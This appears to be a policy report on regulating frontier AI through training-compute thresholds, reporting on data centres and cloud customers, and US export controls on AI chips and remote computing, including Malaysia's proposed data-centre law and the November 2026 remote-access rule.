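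A regulator with access to company records can check a compute figure better by calculating it both from chip-hours and from the model's design. DeepSeek said that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 10^25 FLOP. The model's design implies 3.3 × 10^24, so the chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak, which is believable. If the result had been 3%, a regulator would have had good reason to ask how the rest of the chip time was used.

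The developer may have used most of its research compute for experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024, and these don't count toward a model's training compute. A cluster's total output therefore gives only an upper limit on that figure. For a more precise estimate, an inspector would need the logs of individual jobs and a way to check that the logs were complete.

The European Commission can legally require a developer to disclose its compute totals. It can send a binding request for information, fine the developer for a false or incomplete answer and carry out its own evaluation if the answer is inadequate. It used its power to request information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring, copyright and training data rather than compute totals. In November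 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Putting these subjects ahead of compute totals is a sensible use of limited staff, since nobody doubts that the leading developers are above the compute threshold, and companies close to it have more reason to miscount.

The three state laws rely even more on developers' honesty. California does not require developers to publish training compute with a model, and New York does not require it in the ownership statement. California's SB 53 does require the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify them.

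### How a fixed line ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a fall of nearly threefold a year. The highest recent estimates are around sixtyfold a year. They differ partly because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, whereas the higher estimates use the test scores of finished models, which also benefit from distillation and reinforcement learning.

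If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the compute needed after *t* years is:

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after using an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train it. If the compute needed to match a model falls threefold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 with less than 10^26 FLOP after about 18 months, around when the New York and Illinois laws take effect. If it falls sixtyfold a year, a developer could have done so before the end of 2025. Getting below the EU's threshold would take about three and a half years at the slower rate and less than one year at the faster rate.

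The fast rate is hard to believe over long periods. After three years of sixtyfold annual gains, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would need less than 5 × 10^19, which a single H100 could perform in a day and a half. No developer has reported a reduction close to that. But even at threefold a year, the same model would need only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026, a twenty-fifth of the EU's threshold.

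DeepSeek has already trained capable models with fewer than 10^25 operations. By its own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3's base model into R1, which reasons at length before it answers. This took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the time used for V3, yet R1 scored 80% on an American mathematics competition where V3 had scored 39%. The EU and the American states all count reinforcement learning, but a regulator can infer almost nothing about such a jump from a 5% increase in the total.

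Compute used after training, for example to generate many answers and keep the best, isn't included in the total. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens, so 10,000 attempts take 2 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could do this in about an hour and a half at the 40% utilisation used earlier. The gain from extra attempts depends on how easily the operator can recognise the best one, so it is largest for work such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

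A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models as compute becomes cheaper. Grok 4 used fifty times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 is unlikely to be among the most advanced, but the law presumes that it is, and its developer has to prove otherwise. No single threshold solves both problems, because raising it would spare this developer but exempt more of the efficient models that worry critics, while lowering it would cover more of those models but also more ordinary ones.

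### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. They argue that regulators should use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and should base any further requirements on tests of the model itself. Compute works as a filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can, in principle, check it. A compute threshold also exempts small companies automatically, since they can't afford enough compute to reach it.

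Current laws mostly follow this advice. In California, a developer can still release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but a large developer must define which capabilities it would consider dangerous, test for them and explain what it will do if it finds them. If a rule like this covers a model unnecessarily, the developer has to do some extra paperwork. The burden would be considerably greater under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would require every model above the threshold to go through a government programme before release.

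A filter that lets dangerous models through is a more serious problem, and the efficiency figures suggest this will happen more often. Supporters of thresholds can reply that the largest developers use the same efficient methods and have more compute, so a new dangerous ability should usually appear first in a model above the threshold. Regulators would then have some warning before smaller developers caught up. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed falls tenfold in about two years. If it improves sixtyfold a year, the same fall takes less than seven months, which leaves little time to write a new rule. The argument also fails for specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, whose abilities do not first appear in larger general-purpose models.

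One alternative is a threshold that rises with the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning calculate that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would add about 14 to 16 models a year, a workload that a regulator could plan for. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the rule would cover its model, because a competitor might start a larger run the next month, and companies rarely announce the size of their runs.

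Capability tests measure what regulators care about, and the AI Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its definition. But a test needs a trained model, so the result comes after most of the training and perhaps after someone has stolen the weights. Tests also go out of date quickly, and a developer can get a low score by making little effort to bring out a model's abilities. They work better as a second step, for models that a simpler rule has selected.

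### Rules based on the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the rules to companies instead of individual models. A company that spends, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development would have duties covering everything it builds. It could not avoid these duties by distilling a large model into a small one or by moving compute from training to inference. The rules could also cover practices that have little to do with any one model, such as how a company protects its weights or uses unreleased systems in its own research.

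Anthropic suggested a similar approach in July 2025, when it proposed national transparency rules. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion. The rules would cover Anthropic and its main rivals but exempt smaller companies that might one day compete with them.

Revenue is easy to check, especially for companies with published accounts, and developers know in advance whether they have passed the threshold. But it is a weaker guide to who can build a dangerous model. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train with more than 10^26 FLOP and still avoid California's duties for large developers. It would have to publish basic facts about any model it released and report critical incidents, but it would not have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks.

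A test based on research spending would catch this start-up. It would be harder to apply to Google or Meta, because a regulator would need an accounting rule for chips that switch between AI research and other work. Neither kind of company test would cover a small group that fine-tunes a powerful open model for a dangerous purpose, and the compute thresholds don't either.

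## Reporting of data centres and cloud customers

A training threshold applies only to a company that develops a very large model. The cluster exists before the model does, and its owner may be a different company. Some governments have therefore tried to place duties on whoever owns the hardware or rents it out. The United States went furthest in 2023 and 2024 but never turned its proposals into permanent rules. Existing duties mostly concern electricity and water use, which reveal little about the chips or who uses them.

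### The American cluster threshold

President Biden's order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The requirement applied to clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training and whose machines were in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Machines connected only through other machines counted as part of the same cluster.

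Dividing the threshold by the H100's 16-bit speed gives the number of chips:

10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

But the order named no numerical precision, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out. At 8 bits each chip is twice as fast, so about 50,500 are enough to reach the threshold. The order also didn't mention sparsity, and Nvidia's figures with sparsity are twice as high, which lowers the number to about 25,000. The owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued that it had nothing to report, while an official using the 8-bit speed would have disagreed.

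A cluster just large enough to be reported could perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models, in about a month. The reports would have given the government a list of the owners whose hardware could train such a model in that time.

Measured at 16-bit precision, the threshold was close to the computing power of the world's largest site in September 2024. Two years later, a single building at Abilene exceeded it, and Colossus 2 exceeded it nearly 15 times over. A company would now reach the threshold with about 40,000 Nvidia GB200s, or 20,000 at 8-bit precision.

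### The proposal for quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, was responsible for collecting the reports. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies that it believed were developing or planning very large models. In September it published a notice in the Federal Register (2024) proposing to replace this single survey with regular reports.

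Companies would have had to notify BIS by email every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations and any new cluster above 10^20 operations per second, including those planned for the next six months. A company that expected to open a cluster in September would have had to declare it by 15 April. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that later had nothing to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

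BIS also considered changing the definition of a cluster. The proposed text specified speeds "without sparsity", which removed one source of confusion, but it still didn't name a precision. It raised the required network speed to 300 gigabits per second, but it was unclear whether this applied to each link or to all the links together. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. Two buildings with a fast enough connection would then have counted as one cluster, which matters if companies begin to split training runs between sites. An owner might still have stayed below the threshold by dividing its chips into groups with slower connections between them, though this would have made the chips less useful for training.

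The proposal also required oddly little information about clusters. The subjects that BIS's questions had to cover all concerned models: training activities, security, ownership of model weights and the results of safety tests. The list omitted a cluster's location and computing power, both of which the order had required, although BIS could have added questions about them.

The duty would have covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Oracle, as the owner of the chips at Abilene, would presumably have reported the cluster, while OpenAI would have reported any training run above the model threshold. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to be above either threshold at the time. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

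In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds. The objection is weaker for clusters than for models, because a cluster report describes hardware, without any presumption that the cluster is being used for something dangerous.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had completed the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, which relies on a copy from November 2024, lists the rule as a proposal, and no final version appears to have followed. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but left in place the legal power to require them, which comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president demand information from companies to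 assess whether American industry can support national defence. A later administration could order another survey without a new AI law, provided Congress keeps the relevant part of the Act in force.

### Identity checks for foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed separate duties for companies that rent out computing power. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), applied to "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents processors or storage and runs its own software on them. Its first purpose was to identify foreign hackers who rent American servers, carry out an attack and move on. The department added AI training because hackers could train models on rented clusters to help with such attacks.

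Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying its customers. It would have collected at least the following from everyone who applied for an account:

- name and address
- email address and telephone number
- means and source of payment
- the internet addresses used to access or manage the account

The provider would have used this information to decide which customers were foreign, then verified only those customers' identities. If a customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised "substantial control" over it. If five foreign investors each own 20% of a company, none meets the ownership test. The provider would then have had to decide whether any of them had substantial control, a term that the department was still asking the public to help define.

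Foreign resellers would have had to run similar checks. An American provider that knew a reseller had failed to correct its problems would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. Providers would also have certified their programmes to the department every year and described the tools they used to detect large training runs. But foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies would not have counted as American providers, so a customer might have avoided the checks by renting from a subsidiary that ran its own data centre.

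A provider would have had to report a foreign customer's large training run whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction that resulted, or could result, in a model with dangerous cyber capabilities. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, which officials could infer if a provider had deliberately avoided the facts. The duty to report could therefore have begun when a customer signed a contract, before any training started. At a minimum, the report would have identified the customer and disclosed that the run existed.

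The 2023 order left the department to decide which models were covered. Until it did, the order covered models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster above the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A training run of that size takes about 70 million H100-hours at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, so a cloud provider would almost certainly notice it when billing the customer. But the provider would not know what the hours were used for, and if a customer divided the work among several providers, each would see only its own share.

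The identity checks applied to much more than AI, because the definition of a provider covered content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users, and several other ordinary internet services. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from an association whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses. In an earlier consultation, some companies had warned that determined hackers would evade identity checks and that honest foreign customers would move to foreign providers. These objections are strongest for a hosting company with thousands of customers who each pay a few dollars a month, and much weaker for a contract worth hundreds of millions, where the provider already has a strong commercial reason to find out who is paying.

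AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and there is no sign that the department has completed it since. The rule rests on two presidential orders. Trump issued the first in January 2021, and it covers the basic identity checks. Biden issued the second, which covers the reports on training runs and the duties for foreign resellers, and Trump later revoked it. The department could therefore still finish the part of the rule aimed at hackers, but it would need another legal basis for the part aimed at AI.

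### What owners have to report today

As of December 2026, an American company that builds a very large cluster in the United States, for its own use or for American customers, appears to have no general federal duty to report its chips. The closest requirement is the export rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires data centres to obtain a licence if they supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, and it also requires monthly reports and customer checks. Because that duty depends on who the customer is, the rule cannot produce a list of America's largest clusters.

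Some information becomes public through laws written for other purposes. For example, SpaceX disclosed the number of chips in the first cluster at Colossus 2 in its stock-market filing, and permits for gas turbines are public. A private company that takes its power from the grid may not have to publish either kind of document.

American legislators have focused more on data centres' use of electricity and water. In one exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, which was introduced in July but has not become law, would require data centres to disclose their emissions and their energy and water use.

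The European Union already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year on their operations, including their electricity and water use, floor area and waste heat, under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a supplementary regulation of 2024. At Abilene's ratio of computing power to electricity, 500 kilowatts supports about 620 H100e, so the European threshold is roughly 160 times lower than the former American threshold for clusters. But operators do not have to report how many AI chips they have or who their customers are.

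Britain has concentrated on keeping data centres running. It classed them as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require operators of sites of 1 MW or more to register with a regulator and report serious incidents. The government would then have a list of large data centres, but not a count of their chips.

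In China, a project that expects to use more than 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 570 kilowatts, needs an official energy review before construction. Companies that rent out data-centre space or cloud computing also need a telecommunications licence. State companies run the electricity grid and the main telecoms networks and own many data centres, so Chinese officials probably know much more than these procedures require companies to report, though little of that information reaches outsiders.

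Energy figures are a poor substitute for a chip count, because some chips do far more computation per watt than others. Water use is even less informative, since a closed cooling loop can serve a large cluster with very little water. Neither figure identifies the customer using the chips.

### Malaysia's plan

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a proposed law that would require data centres to declare their electricity use and how many GPUs they import. Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026) reports that the government also wants to know where each data centre is, and who is behind its operator and any large cloud company using it. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, 55 of which are operating, and officials would continue to monitor projects after approval.

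The reason for the law is that restricted American chips may be passing through Malaysia to China. Johari said that tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. Malaysia already controlled such exports. The latest requirements, which the Jakarta Post dates to July 2025, apply when chips leave the country, so officials cannot use them to find out which chips remain in the data centres.

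The plan narrowed within weeks. Operators will have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. This suits the immediate purpose, but the records would omit any large cluster of other chips and so could not serve as a count of Malaysia's AI compute. The government expects to put the bill before parliament in 2027.

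Johari's ministry also admitted that it did not yet have details of the data centres' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable, because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators may not have the information themselves. A colocation operator provides the building, power and cooling, while its tenants bring their own servers. The operator can measure a tenant's electricity use but may not know who is using the tenant's chips over the internet, particularly if the tenant rents to a reseller.

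This lack of knowledge is already a practical problem. The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* reports that Malaysia has promised to tell operators not to host or serve companies that Washington has blacklisted. Operators can refuse to sign leases with these companies, but they can't exclude a company if they don't know it is using their data centres.

Enforcement details are also missing. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that Johari did not say whether operators would have to declare chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, a tenant that had exported 1,000 restricted GPUs could show an inspector 1,000 others, and electricity use varies too much to establish whether the original GPUs are still there.

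Even an accurate record would not make a suspicious arrangement illegal. When reporters asked about Speedmatrix, a company accused of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users, Johari replied that he could see no law to investigate it under if it had bought the GPUs for its own data centres. (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) carries the remark. He later said that Malaysian agencies were checking the company.)

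### Whether a register would be worth having

A compulsory register of large clusters would replace estimates with declared figures. It would add little about the location and approximate size of the largest sites, which Epoch AI can already work out from satellite images and permits. Quarterly reports might even be less current than those estimates, since the largest site grows by about a third in one quarter if its computing power doubles every seven months.

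Reporting would add much more information about things that satellites cannot see. Google, for example, could tell a regulator from its own records how much compute Google DeepMind uses, which outsiders can estimate only within a wide range. A register could also include chips in storage, the speed of the network between buildings and plans for the next six months. A government can punish a company for a false declaration.

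Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A competitor that knew how many chips a developer had ordered could guess when the developer's next model was due. BIS therefore chose to keep the reports confidential. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The government would learn what it needed under this arrangement, but researchers and the public would still have to rely on outside estimates. Publishing national totals or year-old figures would help them while revealing little about any one company.

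Keeping the reported information secure is a harder problem. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. Descriptions of how companies protect their buildings and model weights would be more dangerous to leak than addresses, since anyone can find a gigawatt data centre on a map. BIS proposed to ask about that protection in the same set of questions. A government that wanted only a count of chips could leave those questions out, which would make the register much less useful to a thief.

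The reporting burden is a weak objection as long as the threshold stays high, because 330 hours of paperwork a year is negligible for a company that can afford a cluster of that size. Universities and small cloud companies would notice the burden if the threshold fell, or if it stayed at 10^20 operations per second while chips improved. BIS had promised to update its definitions for this reason.

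The American proposal was weakest on verification. The Defense Production Act allows officials to inspect a company's records and premises, but BIS planned to rely on emailed answers. BIS could improve this by asking each company in the chain about the next. At Abilene, Crusoe would name Oracle as its tenant, Oracle would declare its chips and name OpenAI as the customer, and OpenAI would report how much computing power it received. An official could compare the three reports, and a company hiding a large part of the cluster would need its business partners to lie as well. The method is less useful at Colossus 2, where SpaceX owns the site and uses some of the chips itself. For those chips, an inspector would have to check SpaceX's declaration against Nvidia's sales records or count the racks.

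## Export licences for chips and for remote computing

The United States left its reporting rules for large clusters unfinished, but it has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022. A company needs a licence to send a restricted chip abroad, so officials can stop a sale before the buyer has the hardware. At first the controls mainly affected shipments to China. Since 19 November 2026 they have also applied to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

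### How a chip control works

The seller first classifies the chip, mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). A chip is in the most restricted category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. It is also in that category if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. The density test is meant to cover small, efficient chips, which a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers. A chip of 200 square millimetres with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 10 and therefore needs a licence.

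A second category, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips. It applies to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just low enough to fall outside both ranges.

The seller then checks where the chip is going and who is buying it. US rules place countries under an American arms embargo, including China, in group D:5. Since November 2023, a sale has also needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. A sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore needs a licence.

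If a sale needs a licence, BIS, the export-control agency, reviews the application. It almost always refuses under a "presumption of denial", but weighs each application individually under case-by-case review. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing its review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

Most of these chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which would normally put them outside American export law. The "foreign direct product rule" extends that law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Chip factories depend on American tools, so sending a chip made in Taiwan to China can require an American licence. The chip remains controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, according to National Law Review (2026). BIS added further rules of this kind for chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct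 Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 rules restricted advanced chips and the equipment for making them. BIS was worried about military and police uses. A later BIS rule, which FR Tracker reproduces, lists electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and mass surveillance among these uses.

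The original test for chips combined computing speed with the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links than the A100 and H100 but the same computing speed. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the test for link speed, added the density test and extended licensing to more countries. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits.

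Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of these chips probably went on to China, but often they didn't need to, because a Chinese company could use them over the internet and apparently stay within the law.

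In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the world chip market through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences worldwide, with some exceptions. The United States' 18 closest allies could buy chips with few limits, while countries under an arms embargo remained almost shut out. Each remaining country had a basic allocation of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

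Small orders were exempt from the allocation. Under this exemption, a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, which the White House equated with about 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A data-centre company could get more by becoming a "validated end-user". Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single authorisation to build in most of the world, while other companies could get authorisation only for specified locations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

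In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the dozens of countries in the middle tier. But BIS had no replacement ready, and the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

### Individual agreements and sales to China

The administration negotiated with individual countries instead. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5 GW data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, each authorisation covered nearly 90,000 H100e, more than the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for an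 entire country.

Individual agreements let the US government ask for security measures or investment tailored to each buyer. They are less predictable for companies in other countries, which can't look up how many chips they may buy. In early 2026 the department drafted a new tiered system for exports, but withdrew it in March.

Policy on China changed more often. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20, and in August Trump agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December he approved the much stronger H200 for selected Chinese customers, this time for 25%. (Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports both percentages but attributes the August deal to the H200 as well.)

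BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100 and its memory, though faster, runs at 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's GB200 exceeds the TPP limit, at roughly 39,600.

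The text in the Federal Register sets conditions meant to protect American buyers. A seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The seller must also show that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If each chip were only as powerful as an H100, together they would provide nearly as much AI compute as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, about 1 million H100e. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later stopped sending H200s to China, so the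 approvals show only how much computing power the government was willing to allow.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text published in the Federal Register, is an interim final rule. It took effect on publication, on 19 November, although BIS is accepting comments for 60 days. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this unusual statement as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue it. (The rule itself refers to AI as "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.)

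Under the central provision, anyone who sends advanced chips or servers to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as Macau.

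Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned, so the limit is easy to convert:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 39,600 ≈ 300 GB200s

Three hundred GB200s fill just over four racks. A cluster of 760 H100s needs about 1 MW, and the United States' former reporting threshold for clusters was about 130 times its computing capacity. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the cluster would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for the most capable models. Such a cluster could still do important work. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which 760 chips could supply in five months.

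The low limit also makes it harder for a customer to avoid the rule by splitting its order among suppliers. A Chinese company that wanted 100,000 H100s without a licence would need more than 130 suppliers, and it would struggle to train one large model on chips scattered among them. Splitting orders is more practical for inference.

An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing the chips among its own buildings. The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which are sites that share resources, balance work or copy data between them over a network. Most cloud companies connect their sites in at least one of these ways. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that it is less clear how to count separate customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same operator, their total is above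 12 million TPP, but neither exceeds the limit alone.

The supplier also has to consider its customer's customers. Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to an Australian company, which uses them to train a model for a Chinese bank. The preamble to the rule treats this as computing "for" the bank, even if the Australian company merely provides the bank with a model. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to rewrite contracts so that they can ask what their customers do with the chips.

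### Customer checks and chips already in place

Suppliers can no longer easily defend themselves by saying they didn't know how their chips would be used. A supplier must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use until the supplier resolves the doubt. Malaysian operators who have promised their tenants confidentiality may therefore have trouble buying more chips, whatever Malaysian law requires.

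Chips that a data centre operator already owns can also need a licence. If the operator starts providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though no chip has moved. Operators therefore need to keep a running total of the computing power these companies rent.

Data centres that already served such customers when the rule took effect must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. A pending application is not enough. The rule applies to those providing a "significant volume" of computing power. Katten takes this to mean the 12 million limit, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the rule never defines the phrase. An operator that rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies is safe if Katten is right, but can't be sure of that without a definition.

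BIS exempts computing that a data centre provides exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese shopping site can therefore rent a large cluster abroad to choose which goods to show its users, but not to generate text, images or software. The supplier must send BIS a report giving the customer's name, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. Katten found that the preamble contradicts this exemption by suggesting that operators serving recommender systems can continue for only 90 days without a licence.

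The exemption is also hard to police, because the report describes only the customer's intended use, and the same chips can do other work. An operator that can monitor the jobs on its machines could check what the chips are used for, but one that only rents out the hardware may have to trust its customer.

### Disputes over the rule's reach

An older rule, still in force, restricts chip exports "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says that this rule has always covered chips in third countries if a restricted company bought them or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. If a Chinese company has rented 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s since 2024, the supplier may therefore have breached the old rule, even though 600 is below the new limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS advises companies in violation to report themselves.

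National Law Review mocks this as the discovery of a ban that nobody had noticed. BIS had once advised that providing computational capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote use. WilmerHale regards that support as a sign that BIS believed it lacked the authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. A company facing penalties could use this history in its defence.

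The rule also appears to exclude data centres inside the United States. BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and American export law regulates movements of goods to, between and within foreign countries. A Chinese company that rented chips in Virginia would be easier for American officials to reach, but the proposed identity checks that would have covered it have not been finalised.

### Five more countries

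The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them. BIS will review applications case by case, considering each country's own controls and its cooperation with American investigators. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. BIS also threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion.

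Holland & Knight's account of the new requirements also includes the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved companies. BIS's summary does not mention the UAE. The practical difference may be small, because the UAE was already in one of the country groups for which sellers needed licences, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule restores those requirements.

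American companies are exempt in the five countries. Microsoft, for example, would not need a licence for chips going to its own data centre in Malaysia. But the exporter would have to report the shipment to BIS by the first business day of the following month, with these details:

- the companies involved and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any other end users
- the chip's model, control category and TPP
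- the quantity and the date

These reports and the licence applications should give BIS a good record of new chips entering the five countries, but they will not cover chips that arrived earlier. They also record shipments rather than use, so BIS would still depend on the operators to learn who rents the chips.

Another part of the rule concerns companies that design chips and have them made elsewhere. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS already presumed that advanced processors from a foundry such as TSMC were restricted AI chips unless the foundry could show otherwise. The November rule removes some ways of overcoming that presumption when the designer or its parent is in a country to which exports need a licence. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from having their own AI chips made abroad, but it also affects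 some friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

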